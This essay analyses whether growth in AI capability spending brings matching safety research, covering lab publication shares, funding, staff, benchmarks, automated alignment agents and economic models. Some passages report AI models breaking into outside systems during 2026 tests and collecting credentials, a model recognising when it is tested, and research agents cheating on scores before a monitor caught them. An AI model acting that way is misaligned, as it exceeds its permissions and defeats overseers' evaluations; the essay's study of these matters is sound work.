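Anthropic's decline may come from how it publishes. Finke suggested that the capability side of the company could have become more vocal, for instance about its programming tool Claude Code. A reader also pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched, and Finke agreed that a new version should include it. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific applications that has little to do with its frontier models. This lowers its safety share, so the figure doesn't show how the company divides its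 effort on those models.

A critic in the discussion of Finke's post raised a more basic objection. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability results after a delay of about six months. The critic replied that frontier labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, even after a delay, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. If the critic is right, secrecy inflates safety's share of published research at every lab, and that share could rise just because a lab became more secretive. This makes OpenAI's apparent improvement between 2016 and 2025 hard to interpret, because the company published much of its capability research in its early years and far less of it later.

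Finke acknowledged most of these problems and described the study as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what people want to know. Like the paper counts, the study gives every item equal weight. Its results are not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which measures something different over a single week.

### Donors and staff

Donors can support researchers who don't depend on a lab's goodwill. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the charitable funder acknowledged most often in safety papers at the main conferences. In February 2025 it invited applications for technical safety research and planned to award roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. This was a big programme for the field, but the planned grants were equal to about two days of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing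 and infrastructure, which totalled $7.33 billion.

The same $40 million is also small compared with what Anthropic spends on its own safety work, if the estimates above are anywhere near right. Even if research took only a fifth of its computing bill, the company would have spent over $100 million on computing power for safety in six months. Much of the money for safety research therefore now depends on decisions inside companies that also build the models.

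Charitable funding may grow much larger. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and what it calls AI resilience (protection against the harms of AI). In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these areas and on programmes for jobs and communities. Only some of this is safety research in the sense used here, but if a tenth of the $1 billion went to such research, the Foundation would become one of the field's largest donors. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so this money is tied to commercial success in AI.

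Similarly, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists a contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund among the costly things the company has done. At AI companies' present valuations, such gifts can be worth tens of billions of dollars, but a public benefit fund can spend the money on causes other than safety. Both cases suggest that safety funding could grow with capability investment without government involvement, because AI makes its founders and investors rich and some of them give the money to safety. Whether this works depends on a few people choosing to give and on share prices staying high.

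Staff numbers have grown more slowly than either company budgets or papers. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. By these figures, the technical workforce grew by about 26% a year and the whole field by about 40%. The totals add up rough guesses about individual organisations, and they are uncertain for the frontier labs, where outsiders can't easily tell who works on safety. By comparison, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, though most of them presumably do no research.

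Capability spending has grown far faster. Josh You's analysis has Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rising from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about fourfold a year. Set against OpenAI's threefold growth, the staff estimates imply these elasticities:

technical safety staff: ln(1.26) / ln(3) ≈ 0.21

all safety staff: ln(1.40) / ln(3) ≈ 0.31

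Against Anthropic's fourfold growth, the staff elasticities would be about 0.17 and 0.24. All four figures are far below one, while the elasticity of safety papers to other papers was about 3. But the staff figures compare people with money for chips, and capability researchers haven't tripled in number every year either. A fair test would compare safety staff with capability staff. The gap still shows what keeping pace would require. If Anthropic wants to keep safety at 6% of its research computing power, and research stays the same share of its computing bill, its safety researchers will have to find good uses for four times as much computing power each year. A field that grows by 26% a year can do that only if each researcher uses roughly three times as much as the year before, probably with AI agents running most of the experiments.

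Singapore organised the meeting behind the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) to get companies and governments to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with capabilities. This suggests that its government did not think the market was already closing the gap between the two. The document notes that revenues from frontier models have grown by over 400% in a year and that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy.

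### After the 2026 security incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The incidents gave both companies an urgent reason to move resources towards safety, so they offer some evidence of how the companies respond to a shock.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training and of additional security controls (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). It also held back its largest planned training run. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) links that delay to the hacking ability of a new model, Astra, and says OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, calls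 the decision expensive and admirable.

The delay lasted a few weeks. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra in early September. By then the safety testers had found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

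Anthropic used a testing environment, run by another company, that allowed internet access despite instructions prohibiting it. Four Anthropic models got into real systems without authorisation during exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and one gained administrator access and collected credentials. Anthropic blamed the misconfigured environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. It suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its higher-risk training exercises, and says the training pause lasted several weeks. Separately, it delayed the first training of a new advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft.

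These pauses delayed both companies, but a pause does not by itself transfer resources to safety research. Suppose again that safety uses 6 units and capability 94. If the lab halts a quarter of its capability work, safety's share rises to 7.8% with no additional safety experiments, then returns to 6% when training resumes. It is unclear how much of the idle computing power went to safety researchers and how much went to customers or other training. Protection against theft is also mostly ordinary computer security. It may prevent serious harm by keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but it is not research into how to align one.

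More research might not have prevented recent AI incidents. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many of them, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. A test environment wrongly connected to the internet is one example of a preventable incident.

Anthropic's 6% figure comes from a week that ended ten days before the company disclosed its break-ins on July 30, so it can serve as a baseline. A second sample taken the same way would show whether safety's share rose afterwards and stayed up. The limited evidence about overall pace suggests that capability work soon recovered, if it slowed at all. In September, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in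 November the testing organisation METR concluded, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR did not measure safety's share, which could have risen as development sped up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised new safety and security measures.

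Competition makes it difficult for one company alone to make a lasting shift toward safety. A lab that holds back for a week gives its rivals that week to win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic says it would expect its published figures to change if companies coordinated on a slower pace. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that, beyond admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

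## Does progress in AI capability produce safety research by itself?

Anthropic said in 2023 that a main reason it exists is the need to study safety on frontier models, which takes an organisation that can work with large models and also puts safety first. The same year, Altman called the separation of safety from capability "a false dichotomy" and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If they are right, investment in capability also produces safety research.

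The argument for "capability-enabled safety" makes three claims. First, some failures appear only in capable models. A model that can't plan can't carry out a long deception, so researchers can't use it to learn how to prevent one. Second, some safety methods work only on capable models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering, which helps only if the model reasons well. Third, customers will pay for reliable behaviour, so companies will fund research that produces it.

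Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that was also commercially useful. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, because a model trained this way responds to what the user wants instead of merely continuing the text. But RLHF depends on people judging the answers, and they will struggle once models produce work they can't check. Scalable oversight is meant to solve that problem, but most of its methods are years away from improving a product.

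Even if all three steps hold, the safety share need not rise. Altman wrote that it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, not that it would.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Critics of the labs reply that theory and older models are enough for most safety research, so building stronger models mainly adds danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote in Time in 2023 that capability was running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment.

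One analyst tested both positions on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify how much each one's central result depended on frontier capability. Of the 477 that the model was able to classify, it labeled only 13 as having a central result that required frontier capability.

| Group | Frontier models not needed | Frontier models helped | Frontier models necessary |
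|---|---|---|---|
| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Work with a frontier-lab author | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Work from other known institutions | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

How much safety research depends on frontier models varies a good deal by subject. All 43 papers on theory and agent foundations, and 86.5% of those on interpretability, were done without frontier models. Stronger models helped with 62.5% of the papers on evaluations. Control and monitoring had the largest proportion of papers that needed them, at 8.9%, since a test of how well people can contain a treacherous model means little if the model is too weak to try anything.

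The scores are rough. The analyst checked only ten by hand and agreed with five, although each disagreement was by a single level and none involved the "necessary" category. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, where frontier models probably matter most.

These results favour the critics less than they first appear to, because the classifier compared each paper's models with the best available at the time. Llama 2 7B was well behind the frontier by 2024, but it was still a product of heavy capability investment. The share of work that didn't need frontier models fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023, when capable chat models became widely available, and then stayed roughly level. Capability progress does seem to have made much of the field's research possible. But this is a poor argument for hurrying that progress, because researchers can usually wait for a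 cheaper model to reach the level they need.

A capable model also gives researchers something to study, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay them. Much of the published work could have come sooner if more people had been doing it. The claim that safety research will happen by itself therefore depends mostly on companies having a commercial reason to fund it.

### What AI companies choose to study

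If reliable behaviour sells, companies would be expected to concentrate on safety research that improves their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* provides data to check this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It identifies 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The papers came from the companies' websites and from a search of a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. The study sorts them into eleven categories and considers whether research in each category would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

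| Kind of research | Papers | The company's main incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots, fewer offensive replies |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts skilled staff, may help in designing better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, sales in high-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators and supports claims of safety |
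| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since some remedies would limit useful agents |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak, since any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Privacy law, less misuse |
| Model organisms | 1 | Weak, and may invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Useful products, but no clear culprit when things go wrong |
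| Control | 0 | Could allow the use of models the company doesn't fully trust |

The pattern mostly fits the commercial explanation. Human feedback is the largest category by a wide margin. The researchers expected companies to prefer techniques there that they could use quickly, such as RLHF, over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Interpretability fits less well, because customers hardly notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so its founders' interests may explain them better than sales do.

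The researchers expected companies to keep neglecting three kinds of work. Research on model organisms could alarm the public, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may find it harder to deny negligence later. Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, where it may be unclear whose system was to blame. Safety by design covers alternatives to today's way of building AI, including systems with mathematical proofs of safety, and is too far off for most product plans. The British government's research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into one version of it.

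Companies have good reasons to develop evaluations, but they also have a reason to make them easy to pass. Outside testers who depend on the companies for business may share that reason. A rise in company spending on evaluations would therefore be less reassuring than the same rise at an independent institute.

The 80 papers leave out Google DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI agents, which the search missed, and any robustness research that companies keep secret to avoid helping attackers. Some of the research that looks like a by-product of the market is also already a response to government. Unlearning first attracted interest because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of some general-purpose models.

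Some of this has changed since 2024. Anthropic has done multi-agent safety research, finding that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. It probably studied this because companies now use and sell such teams. Control now has a practical use too, because a lab that lets AI agents run its experiments needs to catch the ones that cheat. Both examples suggest that companies take up a neglected subject when it starts to affect their own operations. Model organisms and safety by design have had no comparable commercial incentive, and the conference counts described earlier include very few papers on model organisms.

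### Safety scores that rise with capability

Customers can also get better behaviour without any safety research, simply because the next model is smarter. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put the models' results in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After rescaling each column to the same mean and variance, they looked for the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination is the first principal component, PC₁, and it gives each model i a single score:

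capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models, the score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

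| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable-oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
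| Calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks in the table are effectively capability benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about roughly half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A lab could train a larger model, do no new safety research and still report progress on these benchmarks, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

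Their comparison of two measures of calibration shows how it works. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Let c be the confidence it states and p the proportion of answers it gets right at that confidence. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The left-hand term measures calibration, and the right-hand term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Suppose an old model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A new model is always 80% sure but right 90% of the time, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The new model's score is less than half the old one's, although its calibration is worse. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error measured separately had a correlation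 of only 0.20.

The companies that train the largest models may also do the most safety training, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects, so a high correlation doesn't prove that safety research contributed nothing. The models compared are also old, and the strongest, Mixtral 8x22B, is far below today's frontier, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

One end of the table supports the by-product position, because truthfulness may need little research of its own if it improves with capability. At the other end, sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increased as the models improved, so capability progress created more need for research on them. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants. Grants from governments and charities can therefore inflate the measured share of safety research, much as company publicity can.

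Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a safety method on one fixed model and, as Hendrycks and Mazeika asked, also checking the model's general capability.

### Can AI do the safety research?

With safety staff growing so slowly, labs hope AI systems will do much of the safety work, but the same systems can also speed up capability research.

One forecaster expects most capability research to speed up tenfold before most safety research does. The forecast scores five areas of each on seven factors, such as how long the tasks are, how much they depend on new ideas and how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Four of the five capability areas came out ahead of every safety area. Much of the gap comes from how easily researchers can judge success, where capability averaged 7.5 out of 10 and safety 3.4. Safety did better on another heavily weighted factor, how much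 a shortage of computing power holds the research back. The scores and weights are judgments, made partly by language models. The forecaster spent about a week on them and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly.

A critic replied that capability research will lose some of its advantage. Once models can do tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test a new model will take at least a week, while much safety research can still use short tasks.

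*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) focuses on whether automated safety research would be correct. A capability team can train a model, measure its performance, adjust the training and try again, but a safety team can't release a powerful model to see whether it does something catastrophic. It has to use substitutes such as honesty tests and decide what the results imply, which people often judge badly. If developers train AI systems to produce research that wins human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

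Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%, but if they share a blind spot, the chance is 10%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automation could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work.

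Anthropic has nevertheless made quick progress on narrower problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks with little human involvement. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on scalable oversight by looking for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

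The largest test came in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could mitigate ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its own score and the other agents' scores, and tried again.

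The researchers scored each method by the proportion of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9, it has closed 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, whose scores the researchers combined with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and another AI system read their code to enforce this. The researchers also kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents as a check.

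According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Safetywashing can't explain the gains, because they were always measured against the same model before training.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures the proposals covered. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. The agents could also learn from about 150 scored attempts, while each person had one attempt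 and could not revise it.

The agents were still cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while one person working the full eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a lab's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison favours the automated method, because Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's normal training has to address far more than ten failures.

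A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system more determined to cheat could be harder to catch. They also don't know whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

These results don't refute the forecast. The study had no matching measurement for capability research, so it can't show which would speed up first. It also covered only failures for which good benchmarks already existed, which removed the obstacle that the forecaster thought would hold safety back. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so each failure needs several good benchmarks. Somebody has to notice a new failure and build those benchmarks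 before agents can start work on it. Chen and colleagues themselves expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can't test hundreds of remedies for such failures in a weekend.

### Which safety research comes along with capability

Capability progress is most likely to produce safety research on failures that customers notice and benchmarks can measure. This research includes preference training and work to reduce false answers and resist common jailbreaks. Companies already pay for it, and AI agents are making it cheaper. It probably needs little subsidy to continue, although a company may still stop once its product is good enough to sell.

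Making safety research cheaper may not be enough to get companies to do it when the result has little commercial value. An agent could try hundreds of ways to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a model, but a company gains less from that than from making the model better at programming, so it may not do the work unless a rule requires it or its reputation is at risk. Companies also have little commercial reason to build model organisms, and a successful experiment can embarrass them. Researchers outside the labs can do much of this work on older, cheaper models if somebody funds them.

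It is harder to tell whether progress in AI capability will drive research on interpretability, control and multi-agent safety. Companies have growing reasons to do this research, but mostly where it helps their current products, and progress is difficult to measure. Agent foundations and safety by design get little help from either the market or today's automated researchers. Commercial incentives are also poorly suited to the final judgment of whether a new model is safe to release, because a company needs that judgment for every model it sells but profits sooner when the answer is yes.

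## Do economic models predict that the safety share rises as AI investment grows?

Some economic models predict that safety's share of research will rise as an economy grows. The best known of them attributes this to rising wealth and assumes that someone acting for society as a whole decides what researchers work on. Models of companies are less encouraging. One implies that safety work grows more slowly than the market, and another implies that close rivals cut back on safety to win.

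### Safety as a luxury

Growth theorists treat safety as something people want more of as they get richer. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, begins with a gamble he compares to Russian roulette. Each generation either does research or stops. Research usually raises consumption by a growth rate g, but with a small probability π it kills that generation. Taking the risk is worthwhile if

g > V × π / (1 − π)

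where V is the value of a period of life divided by consumption in that period. If V is 4, people value a year of life at four times what they consume in a year.

The answer depends on how V changes as people get richer, which depends on a number called γ (gamma). When consumption rises by 1%, the satisfaction from one more dollar falls by about γ percent. If γ is one or higher, V rises with consumption, because an extra year of life becomes more valuable while an extra dollar becomes less so. With γ = 2 and suitable units, V equals consumption minus one. The table shows whether 2% growth justifies a 0.1% chance of disaster.

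| Consumption | V | Growth needed to justify the risk | Is 2% growth worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9% | Yes |
| 21 | 20 | 2.0% | About break-even |
| 50 | 49 | 4.9% | No |

A society with ten times the consumption in the top row would stop all research. With γ = 0.5, V would stay at 2 however rich people became, so they would never stop doing research.

Researchers can also work on making the world safer, so Jones built a fuller model with two kinds of scientist. Some invent things to consume and others invent ways to save lives. (Economists call the study of such choices directed technical change.) In the long run, the best policy moves nearly all scientists into life-saving research if

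γ > 1 + β

where β is the percentage by which the death rate falls when spending on life-saving goods rises by 1%. Two things happen as society gets richer. Each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, at a speed that depends on γ − 1, and there are fewer deaths left to prevent, at a speed that depends on β. If lives gain value faster than deaths become rarer, it makes sense to keep moving people into safety. Otherwise they should drift back to making consumer goods.

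For a rough illustration, let 5% of people work on safety, and let consumption and life-saving goods per person both grow tenfold. The ratio of safety workers to everyone else then changes by a factor of 10^(γ − 1 − β). If β is 0.3, a γ of 2 raises safety's share from 5% to about 21%, while a γ of 1.2 lowers it to 4%. (In the full model the two kinds of goods grow at different speeds, so the exact figures would differ.)

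Jones estimated β from American data for 1960 to 2007, when death rates fell by 1.2% a year and health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 0.29, which means γ would need to exceed about 1.3. This estimate of β is probably too high, because it attributes the whole fall in death rates to health spending. Research on financial markets and on how much people work often finds values of γ above 1.5, but some studies of how people spread their spending over time suggest values below one. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007, as the model predicts when γ is high.

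The health figures don't show what companies would have spent on their own, because the money came from industry, government, charities and universities together. People also buy medicine for themselves, whereas a safer AI system protects even those who paid nothing for it. Jones sets aside such effects on other people, although he notes that they may matter for existential risks, and has a planner allocate the scientists. He adds that simple market versions of his model would show the same trends. But each person's safety in his model depends on what that person buys, so this result is little evidence about a danger that everybody shares.

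### When everyone shares the risk

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted the model to catastrophes that would end civilisation. The chance of catastrophe per year, δ, depends on the whole economy's consumption C and its whole output of safety goods H:

δ = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is larger than β, risk grows with the size of the economy, and a constant safety share eventually fails. Aschenbrenner's illustrative values are 0.4 and 0.3. If C and H both grow tenfold, the risk rises by 26%. To keep it level, H would have to grow about 21.5-fold, which is an elasticity of ε/β, or 1.33. (H is the output of safety work rather than the money spent on it, so this isn't quite the elasticity in the earlier sections.)

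When risk grows with the economy in this way, the best policy raises safety's share for any value of γ. But the shift is fast enough to give humanity a chance of long-run survival only if γ is above one. If ε is much larger than β and returns to research diminish quickly, no allocation prevents an eventual catastrophe. Aschenbrenner considered this last case "surprisingly possible" given the sparse evidence.

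The shift also comes late. Aschenbrenner's simulation covers 1,600 years and places the present at year 600. At that point, nearly all scientists still work on consumption. Society first moves ordinary workers into applying the safety technology it already has, and only later moves scientists into inventing more. So a model in which the safety share rises in the long run doesn't imply that safety's share of research is rising now.

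*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reworks the argument around a planner who decides how much possible consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor enough to value every extra dollar highly. After a threshold date, the sacrifice keeps growing. In the paper's example, where technology grows by 2% a year and γ is 1.5, the fraction of possible output that people consume falls in the long run by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years. Consumption still rises by 0.8% a year, and the annual risk falls by 0.4% a year.

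The present is year 75 in that example and risk starts to fall around year 100, so the planner spends nothing on safety for roughly another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unappealing. If the first few dollars of safety spending were extremely effective, the planner would start spending earlier, while risk was still rising.

According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model in which risk came from consumption rather than technology. The distinction matters for AI because the danger comes from what a system can do, not from how much people buy. In the 2024 model, risk rises with the level of technology, which addresses part of the objection.

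### Somebody has to make the shift

None of these models explains how researchers would move into safety if nobody had both the authority and the motive to move them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy follows a fixed timetable instead of responding to technology. Let risk at time t be technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), a factor that represents steadily improving protection. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, total risk over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5 under the same timetable, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

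*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is much more optimistic when its model includes a planner who responds, concluding that faster technological growth then often lowers total risk. The revised abstract still attributes part of this effect to the planner's growing willingness to pay for safety. A government could play that role for AI through grants or regulation, but if it doesn't, this mechanism is missing.

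Wealth also grows far more slowly than AI investment. At 2% a year, consumption takes 35 years to double, whereas Anthropic's spending on computing has been doubling about every six months. If public preferences shift only as consumption rises, they would barely change over several generations of models. AI could make people richer much faster, but dangerous systems might arrive before that happens.

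A strong case for spending more on safety also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety research, and that current efforts are too small for the risk. If so, the actual safety share is already below the best share.

### What business customers pay for

Companies have a reason to invest in safety without a planner if their customers will pay for it. In the market that Tsoy models, the supplier of a language model first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains over fees with the firms that build products on the model. Those firms can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers.

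In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot. An agency whose chatbot misleads customers about cancelling a booking will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The higher fee gives the supplier a reason to improve the model, even if nobody blames the supplier for accidents.

More safety data means fewer accidents, but with diminishing returns. A firm keeps adding data until the next example costs as much as it saves. If firms do the safety work themselves, the amount each one chooses is

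k = (r × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + r))

where r is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates, b is the cost of having too little safety data, A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs, and λ is the price of an example.

Tsoy doesn't calculate an elasticity, but one follows from the formula. Because A is proportional to the size of the market, safety data grows by 1/(1 + r) percent when the market grows by 1%. That is 0.5% if r is 1 and 0.67% if r is 0.5. If r is 1 and the market grows tenfold, safety data grows only about 3.2-fold, so its ratio to the market falls by about two-thirds. The supplier's own safety spending also grows more slowly than the market, and in some cases doesn't grow at all. The early data addresses the easiest failures, and a larger market makes it worth addressing harder ones, but not in proportion to the market's growth.

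This calculation holds the cost of accidents constant. More capable models will probably do more important jobs, where mistakes cost more. If b rose in proportion to the market, the elasticity would be 1 for r = 1 and 1.33 for r = 0.5, so safety's share could hold steady or rise. Tsoy's formulas assume fairly small accident costs, so they support this extension only up to a point. They also describe the market for AI products rather than investment in new models, so the elasticities are only a guide to the safety share.

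#### Does competition help?

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can gain sales. It takes most of those sales from its rivals, so the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

Whether this is too much or too little for society depends on how fierce the competition is. Tsoy defines market welfare as the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from its products. Let m be the number of firms and z the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable. Competition pushes the firms' safety target above the level that maximises market welfare if

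z²(m − 1) + z > 2

Two firms can't overinvest in safety. Overinvestment takes more than seven firms when their products are moderately similar (z = 0.5), but three are enough when the products are nearly interchangeable (z = 0.9). This measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Including that harm would raise the best level of safety, so firms would overinvest less often than the formula implies.

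The comparison also holds the number of firms fixed. Adding competitors reduces each firm's sales and profits, so each has less reason to invest. With z = 0.5 and r = 1, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's safety target by about a third. The supplier has more reason to invest because its work serves more customers, and with enough customers it may do all the safety training itself.

The supplier still recovers only part of the gain from its safety work. Suppose it keeps half the gain, charges subscriptions, and has data that transfers imperfectly, so that 100 of its examples are worth 10 of a firm's own. It then does a quarter of the safety work that would maximise the industry's profit. If the firms are still adding their own training, they make up the difference and the product is just as safe, but at a higher cost, whereas the product is less safe if they have stopped.

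#### Fines and subsidies

A fine makes accidents more expensive, which raises b, and a subsidy makes safety work cheaper for the firm, which lowers λ. Doubling b and halving λ have the same effect in the formula for k. With r = 1, either raises the amount of safety data by 41%. The firm's safety spending also rises by 41% under the fine, but it falls by 29% under the subsidy because the government covers the rest of the cost.

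Fines cost the government little but reduce profits, so they may slow the use of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies raise profits but need public money, and they have to go to the right company. While the firms are doing some of the safety work, a subsidy to the supplier merely lets them do less. Once the supplier is doing all of it, the subsidy should go there. (In a related model by other economists, weak regulation can even reduce safety investment, an effect that Tsoy doesn't find.)

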